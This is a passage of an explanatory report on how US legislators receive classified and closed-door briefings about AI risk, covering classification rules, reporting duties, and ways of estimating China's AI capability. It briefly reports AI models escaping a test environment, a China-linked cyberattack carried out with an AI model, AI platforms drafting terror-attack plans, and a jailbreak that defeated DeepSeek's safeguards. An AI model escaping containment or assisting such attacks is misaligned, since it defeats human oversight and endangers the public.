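# Classified AI briefings for legislators and how lawmakers learn about AI risk

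## What a classified briefing is and how AI became a subject of them

A classified briefing is a session in which officials or cleared companies give legislators, or staff who hold security clearances, information that the law forbids disclosing to the public. The United States Congress has received such briefings on wars, foreign weapons and spying for decades, but artificial intelligence is a recent subject. The first classified AI briefing for all senators took place on 11 July 2023. That morning, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the chamber that it was starting "very close to step 1" on AI (Congressional Record, 2023). By 2026 the companies that build the most advanced systems were also giving classified briefings, and senators were asking whether those companies could keep their systems under control.

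### Secrecy levels, need to know and the SCIF

Most of the classified information that reaches Congress comes from the executive branch, which also decides what to classify. The basic rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials with written authority to classify information choose among three levels, based on the harm they would expect from a leak. Confidential is for damage to national security, Secret is for serious damage, and Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

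Two further conditions for classification matter for AI. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. So when a company privately tests its own model, the result may be a trade secret, but it is not classified unless it comes under government control. The same finding from a government laboratory could be Top Secret. Officials may not classify anything to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. If only a small part of a document is secret, they should move that part into a separate addendum if practicable. For Congress, this is usually a classified annex attached to a public letter, report or bill.

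A clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. The person also needs a "need to know", which under the 2009 order means that someone in the executive branch has judged that they require that particular information for an authorised government task. Members of Congress hold no clearances. They have access by virtue of their office, as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explains in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*. However, the agencies still hold the material, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) notes that such information "can be hard for Congress to obtain".

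Some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, carries restrictions beyond those of its classification level. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the office that coordinates the US spy agencies, allows people to store, use or discuss it only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. A SCIF can be one room or a whole building. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* reported that the 2023 briefing for all senators would take place in a SCIF at the Capitol. Nobody may discuss anything above Secret in a senator's personal office, so a senator who wants to go through a Top Secret assessment of an AI model with an aide has to do it somewhere else, and the aide needs the right clearance.

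### Hearings, closed-door briefings and classified briefings

A hearing is a formal committee proceeding at which witnesses testify, normally in public and on the record, as Kyle Chan did on Chinese AI before the House select committee on China on 16 April 2026. (Committees can also hold hearings in secret, so the word alone does not guarantee an open door.)

A closed-door briefing excludes the press and public, but the law does not necessarily require its content to be kept secret. Senator Bernie Sanders called one for 16 September 2026, at which independent experts were to speak to senators about the dangers of AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). A classified briefing is also closed, and the law forbids disclosing its classified content. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each gave one to House Homeland Security Committee staff in April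 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

Closed-door and classified briefings are both held in private, but they differ in what attendees can do afterwards. People who attended a closed-door briefing can generally repeat the substance, check it with an expert and argue about it in public. After a classified briefing, they can discuss or check the substance only with people who have access, except for whatever the agencies agree to release.

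### Frontier models and why they concern national security

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability existing at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* describes frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose models, which developers train on large datasets and users can apply to many different tasks.

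US policy also has a narrower term, "covered frontier model", and briefers may switch between it and the broader one. The narrower term appears in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures how capable they are at cyber operations. A model could therefore lead the world in biology and still fall outside the definition, and legislators cannot tell from the public text where the threshold lies. The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

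The most immediate reason AI concerns spy agencies and defence committees is that a model that reads code well enough to repair it can also find the flaws an attacker needs. Axios reported that Anthropic held its Mythos Preview model back from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. OpenAI chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

A second worry is that a model might give an amateur knowledge about weapons that only specialists used to have. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators who ran the chamber's AI education effort in 2023, supported funding for work on AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. US defence and intelligence agencies have also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, which makes frontier models part of the government's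 equipment as well as a possible source of attack.

Another concern is loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its maker set. This was largely theoretical when the Senate began its briefings. In August 2026, five senators cited an actual case from the previous month, in which OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, according to a press release from Senator Gillibrand's office.

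### Who informs lawmakers, and what they want

Lawmakers learn about AI from four sources, each with incomplete information: government officials, AI companies, independent experts and advocates, and Congress's own staff and support agencies.

Government officials can describe what intelligence agencies have learned about a foreign laboratory, and they control the results of the classified tests under the 2026 order. They also serve an administration with a policy to defend. The order opens with a refusal to burden AI companies with heavy regulation, so an official who briefs Congress under it has some reason to present the risks as manageable without a new law. An official who wants a larger budget has reason to make a rival look strong. A briefing can be accurate despite these incentives, but they can affect what it leaves out. Officials also control the timing. The Working Group urged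 the executive branch to keep Congress informed about its AI activities "in a timely fashion". *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in October 2026 two Democratic senators were still asking what influence industry had on the voluntary framework, which the administration had not released.

AI companies know more than anyone about their unreleased models, including what a model can do, what went wrong in testing, and often who has tried to misuse it. They come to Congress regularly. OpenAI told Axios that its April session was one of several it held with Senate and House committees that week, in addition to one at the White House. The companies fairly clearly want freedom to release and sell their models, rules they can live with, and protection from competitors. Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the House select committee on China includes an example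 of the last. He said OpenAI had sent the committee a memo in February 2026 accusing Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of "distillation attacks", in which a firm trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's model to copy its abilities. The accusation may well be right, and the White House made a similar one, but OpenAI competes with the firms it accused.

Independent experts and advocates include university scientists, outside testers, think tanks and campaign groups. They mostly work from public evidence, though some have more direct access. Ajeya Cotra, whom Sanders invited, had helped investigate a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their aims differ more than those of any other group, so what members hear depends largely on who is invited. Sanders, who has proposed a pause in AI development, also invited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer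 of the field, and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. A House roundtable described by the Office of Representative Min had a different mix. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but still asked for substantial federal funding for safety research.

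Congress's own staff have the least incentive to promote an agenda. The Congressional Research Service, which writes background reports, is nonpartisan by charter; the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. Personal staff are a little different, since they want their own member to succeed. But staff often lack the clearances to read what their bosses hear, POGO points out. They also lack hands-on experience. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the regulatory debate. As a result, the people whose job is to check a briefer's claims may be unable to read the secret evidence or try the technology.

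### Rival-state risk and risk from the technology itself

AI briefings often conflate two questions. The first is what China or another hostile state can do with AI, and how soon. The second is what advanced AI systems might do, or allow anyone to do, regardless of who builds them.

The 2023 briefing placed more emphasis on rivals. In a letter to colleagues beforehand, Schumer said its purpose was to learn how the United States was using AI for national security and "what our adversaries are doing in AI". On the latter question, Chan told the committee in his testimony that the best Chinese models trail American frontier models by several months or more. This lag is the capability gap, which briefers can measure in different ways. Chan added that Chinese policymakers are less interested in building a human-level general intelligence than in spreading AI through industry and government, so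 China could use AI very heavily even if its best models were far behind.

By 2026, the same briefings covered both questions. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave briefings on the hacking abilities of their own models that also touched on Chinese copying. In September, Schumer asked for a single classified session on the testing of powerful models, technology transfers to China and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a local news report.

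Covering Chinese competition and the dangers of the technology in one briefing saves time, but the two subjects need different evidence. If a briefer tells senators that Chinese models are four months behind, that figure has no bearing on whether an American model can break out of its test environment. If the danger lies in the technology, a four-month lead means that American developers run into it first. The remedies differ too. Export controls and defences against copying address the competition, while testing and containment address the technology. These remedies can conflict, because a narrow lead is a reason to move quickly and a risk of losing control is a reason to delay. The five senators who wrote in August 2026 denied that Congress has to choose. In the text posted by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they argued that clear statutory standards would strengthen national security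 by preserving the incentive to build and use American models. That is plausible for rules that companies can plan around, but harder to believe of a rule that stops a release for months, which is where the conflict would matter.

The two risks sometimes overlap. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst questioned the White House about a cyberattack in which a China-linked group had used Anthropic's AI. Because the group used an American model, comparing Chinese and American models would not have revealed the threat.

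The two questions also differ in how much of the evidence is secret. Evidence about a rival's laboratories often comes from spying, and officials routinely classify it. Companies and outside researchers hold most of the evidence about the technology, and classification rules do not cover it until the government controls it. The NSA's classified testing brings some of that evidence under the same restrictions. A legislator who could once have learned about a model's hacking abilities from an engineer may in future need to enter a SCIF to see the government's measurements of them.

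### Dates, July 2023 to December 2026

- 11 July 2023: The Senate holds its first classified AI briefing for all senators.
- 26 July 2023: Date set for a third all-senators AI briefing, in Schumer's *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*.
- Autumn 2023: The Senate working group hosts nine AI Insight Forums.
- May 2024: The working group publishes its policy roadmap.
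- February 2026: OpenAI sends the House select committee on China its memo on distillation.
- 16 April 2026: The select committee holds a public hearing on AI competition with China.
- April 2026: House Homeland Security members watch a demonstration of AI models stripped of their safeguards.
- 23 April 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic give that committee's staff separate classified briefings.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
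- 30 June 2026: The government lifts its export controls on Anthropic's models.
- July 2026: OpenAI models escape a test environment.
- 1 August 2026: Deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- August 2026: Five senators ask the administration to work with Congress on a statutory framework.
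- 14 September 2026: News breaks of Schumer's request for a new classified all-senators briefing.
- 16 September 2026: Date set for Sanders's closed-door briefing.
- 6 October 2026: News breaks of two senators' letter on the unreleased voluntary framework.
- 2 and 5 December 2026: The NSA, and then Anthropic and OpenAI in a joint statement, issue warnings about encryption.

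## Who in Congress may be told, and how a briefing is obtained

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, but an agency does not have to hand over a particular document because one member asks for it. What a member learns about AI from classified sources depends on their committees, how many of their aides hold clearances, and how much the executive branch is willing to share. Most of the committees likely to write AI law do not receive classified reporting by default, so many members have to seek it out.

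### Members and their cleared staff

Once in every two-year Congress, each representative must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House authorises or its rules allow, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House Homeland Security Committee requires a further oath from anyone on the committee who seeks access. Neither the Senate nor its committees require such an oath from senators.

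Aides generally need a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement, and both chambers cap the number of cleared aides. A representative may have two, and neither may have access to sensitive compartmented information. If a briefing on a Chinese laboratory draws on that material, the representative cannot discuss it with anyone in their office. The same rule applies to aides shared with a committee, because they count as personal staff.

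Each senator may have two cleared aides, plus one cleared fellow or official on loan from the executive branch and one cleared system administrator. Senators on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, or Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs get a third aide, as do those on the appropriations subcommittees for defence and for foreign operations. Serving on Commerce or Judiciary does not qualify a senator for a third aide, but a party leader can waive the limits for an individual senator. A committee's chair decides which staff jobs need a clearance, and in the House the chair must also request it. A ranking member who wants an AI specialist cleared therefore depends on a chair from the other party.

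Congress imposed these limits on itself and could loosen them without the president. A memo on classification reform from NPEC, a nonproliferation think tank, argued that they have "shackled" congressional oversight and backed giving every member at least one personal aide with access to compartmented intelligence, informally called code-word information. The argument against this is that every extra clearance is another possible leak, and both chambers' policies call for keeping staff clearances to an absolute minimum. The case for more cleared aides seems fairly strong for AI, because few members can judge a technical claim about a model without help.

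Clearances also take time. POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) includes a House committee's request that the Sergeant at Arms, the chamber's chief security officer, report the average and median wait. House staff cannot get interim clearances, so if an office hires an AI expert during a fast-moving debate, the debate may end before the expert can read classified material.

### What agencies must report, and to whom

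The main reporting duty comes from the National Security Act of 1947. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The next section, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, puts the same duty on the Director of National Intelligence and agency heads, but only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

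Officials can use "due regard" to delay a report or limit who receives it. It is a weaker justification for telling the committees nothing, because under the general provisions officials may not treat the law as permission to withhold information merely because it is classified.

Agencies have more discretion over what counts as reportable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), each agency decides which of its own activities to report. Examples include activities likely to have a major effect on national security interests and new collection techniques that respond to significant foreign developments. An agency should generally notify the committees within 14 days of its final determination that it should report, so the 14 days do not begin while it is still deciding.

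The duty is also limited to intelligence *activities*, a much narrower category than everything the government knows about AI. It clearly covers an operation to collect information from a Chinese laboratory, but not a company's test of its own model or, on a natural reading, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models. It is less clear whether the duty covers the NSA's classified testing of frontier models. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but officials could describe checking an American model for hacking ability as cybersecurity work, which would weaken the intelligence committees' claim to the results.

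The defence committees (armed services and appropriations, in both chambers) have a separate channel for sensitive military activities, with different notification rules. For example, a senior Pentagon official must brief them every quarter on certain clandestine activities. The Congressional Research Service warns that the military might never report some of its clandestine intelligence collection to the intelligence committees, and that the defence committees might not oversee it properly. The rules do not single out AI, but an AI-assisted military operation could escape proper oversight in the same way.

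Most members sit on none of these committees, and what they receive depends more on the executive branch's goodwill. Axios' *Trump stops sharing* (2025) reported that the White House decided in June 2025 to limit the classified intelligence it shared with Congress, after an alleged leak during the conflict with Iran. An administration source complained that material leaked almost as soon as officials put it on CAPNET, the system for sharing intelligence with Congress. Schumer asked what the president was hiding, while the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, blamed Democrats for the leak. An administration could restrict an AI assessment in the same way, though this dispute was not about AI.

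### The Gang of Eight

The narrowest form of notification goes to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the top member of each party on the two intelligence committees. It comes from the law on covert action, which covers operations meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. The president must normally notify both intelligence committees of a "finding", the document that authorises such an operation, but may limit the notice to the eight if this is "essential" to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests.

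The president must give reasons for restricting access to a finding, and after 180 days must either let all members of the intelligence committees see it or explain why access has to stay limited.

This procedure would cover an operation to sabotage a foreign AI data centre while concealing the American role, but not a discovery that an American model can build a weapon, because that isn't a covert action. In practice, administrations also use Gang of Eight notices for other especially sensitive intelligence. They sometimes tell only the four intelligence committee leaders, known as the Four Corners or Gang of Four, a practice based on custom.

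The usual complaint is that the eight can do little with what they hear. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said in 2006 that they "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reported that Congressional Research Service analysts had found arguably nothing in statute to stop the committee leaders from sharing the information with their committees, and had concluded that the silence is mostly convention. In the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal year 2010, Congress kept the group but tightened some of the reporting rules around it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

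A convention can be as binding as a law if agencies stop sharing information when someone breaks it. AI briefings pose a further difficulty because eight lawmakers without technical staff in the room are badly placed to notice a weak claim about a model's abilities.

Two members of the Gang of Eight in 2026 were Chuck Schumer, as Senate minority leader, and Mark Warner, as vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee. Both still questioned the administration about AI in public that summer and autumn. Agencies may have briefed them privately, but they may also have wanted answers that their colleagues could use, or answers about policy that intelligence briefings don't provide.

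### Where the bills go and where the secrets go

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier models as of early December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish a regime for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Such bills would normally go to the committees that oversee commerce, while the judiciary committees handle questions such as legal liability, but the statutes on intelligence reporting don't name either group of committees.

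The intelligence committees routinely meet in secret. Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress, counted at least ten closed sessions of the Senate intelligence committee in 2025, on subjects including Chinese military expansion and cyber threats. The committee's members hear about China all year, while a senator on Commerce may get an occasional briefing held for the whole chamber.

The mismatch is smaller for homeland security. The House committee's staff received classified briefings directly from two AI companies in April 2026, and senators on the equivalent committee qualify for a third cleared aide. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reported that in November the Senate committee's incoming chair was preparing AI hearings, after government watchdogs found that the four most-used AI platforms had all drafted plans for a terrorist attack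 in the United States when investigators asked. The armed services committees have almost no mismatch, because they receive secret reporting and also write the annual defence authorisation act, which often includes AI provisions.

How much the gap matters depends on the bill. Commerce members can learn a lot about model failures by calling in the companies, which hold most of that evidence in unclassified form. They are worse off if a bill has to set the level of hacking ability at which a model needs government approval. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so lawmakers could end up setting a threshold without knowing the one already in use.

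A member outside the intelligence committees can ask for access to material those committees hold, but the rules differ by chamber. In the House, the intelligence committee's chair decides after consulting the ranking member, according to the Congressional Research Service. The chair may grant full or partial access, offer an oral briefing, or refuse. The committee also decides whether the requesting member may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and the executive branch can ask it to limit access. A member who receives the information must follow the committee's rules on disclosure.

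The House Armed Services Committee has more open rules, which are meant to ensure that any representative who asks and has a need to know can see its classified material. A representative who wants an assessment of Chinese AI might therefore check whether that committee has a copy. When the Senate Intelligence Committee shares material with other senators, it attaches a notice of their duty to protect it and keeps a written record of who received what.

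The U.S. Code also requires the intelligence committees to promptly alert their chamber, or any appropriate committee, to intelligence matters that need its attention. A commerce committee chair could cite that provision to support a request for a briefing on foreign models, but it gives the chair little leverage because the intelligence committee judges what needs attention.

In a letter of 19 November 2026 to Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen about the race for Senate leader, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). It would complement the existing committees, but Hickenlooper did not say whether it would receive intelligence. Unless Congress also added the committee to the reporting laws, it would have to ask the intelligence committees or the agencies for it, like everyone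 else.

### Letters, and the nine questions of August 2026

A letter is the weakest way to seek a briefing. Any member can send one within a day, and publishing it puts the question and its date on record. But a letter from an individual member creates no legal duty to reply. When a letter fails, the recipient has usually either ignored it or restated existing policy.

Members of both parties sent requests to the executive branch in 2026. Schumer asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, for a national plan by 1 July for responding to AI-enabled hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Schumer Presses DHS for Frontier AI Cyber Response Plan for SLTT Governments* (SLTT stands for state, local, tribal and territorial). In September the Republican Todd Young wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to request that the National Security Council hold formal discussions with AI developers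 and cyber experts, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026). A request from the president's own party is harder to dismiss as an attack, but it creates no more legal duty than Schumer's.

The most carefully drafted request came on 3 August. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the head of the White House science office and the national cyber director. They wanted a written reply within 30 days of receipt, unclassified, "with a classified annex if necessary". The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) published the nine questions, which in brief were:

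1. By what public process and standards do officials decide that a frontier model is risky enough to restrict?
2. Which legal powers will they use, and do these include export controls on foreign nationals inside the United States?
3. Which agencies and officials assess the risk and make the decisions?
4. Can independent experts take part in benchmarking models, and under what authority?
5. How can an affected company present technical evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal?
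6. What are the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting a restriction, and how will officials tell an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) from an unacceptable capability?
7. What is the legal basis for changes to a model that officials ask a company to make, even informally, and how do they record them?
8. How will the government avoid cutting off legitimate customers, allies and employees?
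9. Could the recent restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI push customers towards Chinese models?

The first eight are mostly about rules, powers and procedures, which officials could largely explain in public. The ninth calls for an assessment that might depend on intelligence about Chinese firms. The senators' format suits this mix well because it would have required officials to separate the secret part from the rest instead of moving the whole conversation into a SCIF. It also allowed for a reply that uncleared staff could read and check.

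The letter also had weaknesses. It went to six recipients, so each could wait for another to answer. All five senators were Democrats in a Republican Senate, so none could call a committee hearing on their own authority. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) highlighted Warner's intelligence committee post, but the questions went to policy departments and the White House, not to any intelligence agency.

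It is unclear whether the administration replied, and any private reply did not settle the public questions. Two days after the letter, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working on secret safety measures with companies while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold reported that two Democratic senators were asking about it again in October. Schiff has since turned to legislation with the MONITOR Act, which would write a licensing process into law.

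A member who copies the August format could improve the odds of an answer by sending each question to the one official responsible for it and recruiting a signatory from the president's party. It would also help to name the next step if no answer comes, such as a request from a committee chair.

### A briefing for all members, and Schumer's request of September 2026

A party leader can ask for a session open to every member of the chamber. Members then hear the same briefing whether they sit on Commerce or Intelligence, and it is harder for them to claim later that they did not know. A leader's request attracts more attention than an ordinary letter, but the session still depends on officials agreeing to come.

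Schumer used this approach successfully in 2023. As majority leader, he announced three senators-only briefings at once with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, including the classified one. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, he presented them as a way for senators to gain "much-needed" experience of the technology. He controlled the Senate's schedule, had Republican partners, and was dealing with an administration of his own party.

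By September 2026 he had none of the first and third advantages, and his request was his own. According to the local report *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, which summarised his office's statement, he wanted senior administration officials to cover three subjects:

- how the government tests frontier models before deployment, what safeguards exist, and how it assesses potentially severe risks;
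- what it is doing to keep advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and other critical technology from China;
- how it would protect essential services such as hospitals, water and power, as well as schools, elections and phone networks, from attackers who use AI.

The statement gave no date, did not identify the officials who would attend, and did not say that anyone had scheduled the session. It is unclear whether the administration ever agreed to one. As a minority leader, Schumer did have a right to request briefings on any "controlled access program", a category of specially restricted intelligence programme, and the Director of National Intelligence must provide them. But only the four party leaders, the intelligence committees and the appropriations committees have this right, so Schumer could not use it to obtain a briefing for all hundred senators. It also covers AI work only if that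 work is part of such a programme.

The three subjects are also a lot to cover in one session. Model testing involves the NSA and the Commerce Department, export controls belong mainly to Commerce, and the defence of hospitals and water systems involves the Department of Homeland Security. Officials from each could fill an hour or two with prepared statements, leaving little time for questions. Much of what Schumer asked also doesn't obviously need secrecy. If officials explained an unclassified testing policy only in a classified session, senators would have to work out afterwards which parts they could repeat, and cautious ones might repeat nothing. A better request would ask for the unclassified answers in writing beforehand and reserve the classified session for intelligence on China and specific vulnerabilities.

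Some critics object to sessions of this kind even when they succeed. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) called it a "consequential mistake" that Schumer had conducted much of the Senate's 2023 work on AI in private. The objection is stronger against the off-the-record meetings with outside guests than against the one classified briefing, where the law limited what officials could say in public.

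Democrats will take the Senate majority in January 2027, and whoever leads them will be able to schedule an all-senators session again. That leader will still depend on a Republican administration to send the right officials with something useful to say.

### Reporting duties written into law

Congress can require a briefing by statute rather than request one. The statute sets out who must report, to which committees, on what and by when. It stays in force when leaders change, and agencies cannot simply ignore it as they can a letter. But it must first pass both chambers, and agencies then often report late or write reports that meet the wording of the law and reveal little.

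Congress usually requires briefings and reports through the annual defence authorisation act, since it passes one every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to report to the defence committees. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work.

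Pat Harrigan, a representative from North Carolina, proposed going considerably further in the act for fiscal year 2027. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and a dedicated group of analysts to follow the progress of China and other adversaries. The analysts would draw on classified reporting from the spy agencies and keep a secret database of Chinese military AI programmes, key people, supply chains and expected timelines.

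Under the amendment, the defence secretary would send the armed services committees a report on the initiative's staffing and objectives within 180 days of enactment, and brief them on it. The secretary would report to and brief the committees again within another 180 days, and every year after that. Only the later reports would have a classified annex, with specific assessments of Chinese military AI, how well export controls are working, and priorities for countermeasures.

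The secret assessment could therefore arrive almost a year after the president signed the bill, even if the Pentagon met every deadline. That is slow when experts such as Chan put the capability gap at several months. By then, the Chinese models described in the first annex might be one or two generations out of date. A duty to brief members within, say, 30 days of a significant change in the assessment would suit AI better than an annual cycle, though the Pentagon would still decide which changes were significant.

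Harrigan's choice of recipients also leaves the committee mismatch in place. The reports and the annex would go to armed services. Commerce, which would probably handle a bill on frontier models, would have to ask for access, as would homeland security. The analysts would also write classified assessments at least once a year but would not be required to send them to any committee. Congress could fix both problems by adding recipients, which would take a sentence or two.

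The text, dated 16 June 2026, is an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the House may vote on. As submitted, it is a proposal and has no legal force. Anyone relying on it would need to check whether it reached the House floor and survived negotiations with the Senate.

### Withheld money, held nominations and subpoenas

Congress can make a reporting duty harder to ignore by barring an agency from spending part of its budget until it delivers the report or briefing. This works best when the withheld money, such as a travel or headquarters budget, matters to the officials who control the information. Withholding money from the teams that test AI models would slow the work that Congress wants to hear about. The restriction has to become law, so a president can veto it, and negotiators often trade it away in the final bill.

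An individual senator can act more quickly by placing a hold on a nomination, which means refusing to let it pass without the usual delays. A hold needs no legislation or committee support. It is useful only if the administration cares about a pending nominee, and the majority leader can overcome it by using floor time. Representatives have no equivalent, because the House does not confirm nominees. A senator who wants a specific AI assessment released to colleagues could use a hold to get one department's attention, but it is a poor way to obtain regular briefings.

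The strongest tool is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Committees issue subpoenas, and a chair or a majority normally decides, so none of the five Democrats who wrote in August could have issued one alone. If a committee subpoenas the executive branch, the president may claim executive privilege (a right to keep some internal communications confidential). The dispute can then go to court and last longer than the Congress in which it began. A committee that wins still needs a secure room and cleared staff to read any classified documents it receives.

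AI companies are easier to subpoena. They cannot claim executive privilege on their own behalf, and their internal test results are usually unclassified, so a commerce committee could demand a company's records of a model escaping its test environment without going through an intelligence agency. The company may object that the records contain trade secrets or details that would help attackers, and the committee would need to agree on how to protect them. The committee would probably also lose some goodwill. Engineers who spoke frankly in private briefings tend to say less once lawyers are preparing them for testimony, so most chairs would do better to ask first and subpoena only if the company refuses.

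## How a rival country's AI capability is estimated

Briefings on Chinese AI usually leave members with an estimate of how many months China is behind the United States. *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), a press release from the House Committee on Homeland Security, quotes Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the committee, as saying at a war game in July 2026 that "we know China is three to five months behind us". It also quotes him as saying that China is "no longer months behind us". He did not name a model or a test for either statement. Committee members had recently had briefings on Anthropic's Mythos model, so he may have meant hacking ability rather than AI in general, and the size of the gap is quite different for each.

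### What goes into an assessment

The best public evidence comes from testing models that Chinese companies have released. Many of these companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models and compare them with American ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares their hacking skills, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, also compares Chinese and American models.

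CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. On software engineering and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak on the models. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models used as a reference. The jailbreak result is about safeguards, so a briefer should not use it as evidence that DeepSeek's engineers are behind. One objection to relying on CAISI is that its parent department also runs export controls and promotes American technology. But because the weights are public, a sceptic can rerun much of the work. (The models themselves are now several generations old, and nobody should use the 2025 scores to describe China in December 2026.)

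Outsiders can't reproduce every test, because some testers keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Tests also cover only what a company chose to release. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Testing the downloaded model's hacking skill would therefore lead someone to underestimate what Moonshot's engineers can build.

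Published research helps show how Chinese laboratories get their results. Chan pointed the House select committee on China to DeepSeek's "sparse attention", a design that reduces the computing and memory a model needs. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has adopted it. Anyone can read these papers, and a well-funded group can try to reproduce their results. The papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers understand the field, but companies publish late and leave things out, so the papers are a poor guide to what a company can do today.

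Counts of chips and data centres measure how much AI training and other computing a country could do. Outsiders can buy satellite images of data centres, but they have more difficulty checking the estimates of chip sales behind the counts, and they can't tell who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like banks' customer identity checks.

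Company reports of copying are the least reproducible of the public evidence, because only the company holds the account logs.

Secret collection can in principle reach what none of the other methods can, such as unreleased models, smuggling networks and military programmes. It can also reveal what people inside a laboratory believe, though journalists sometimes learn this too. Such information is harder to get than public evidence, but it is not necessarily more accurate. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek privately estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to a report in The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The estimate is good evidence of the researchers' outlook, but they probably know little about unreleased American models, so their guess about the gap is not much better than an outsider's.

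### How many months behind?

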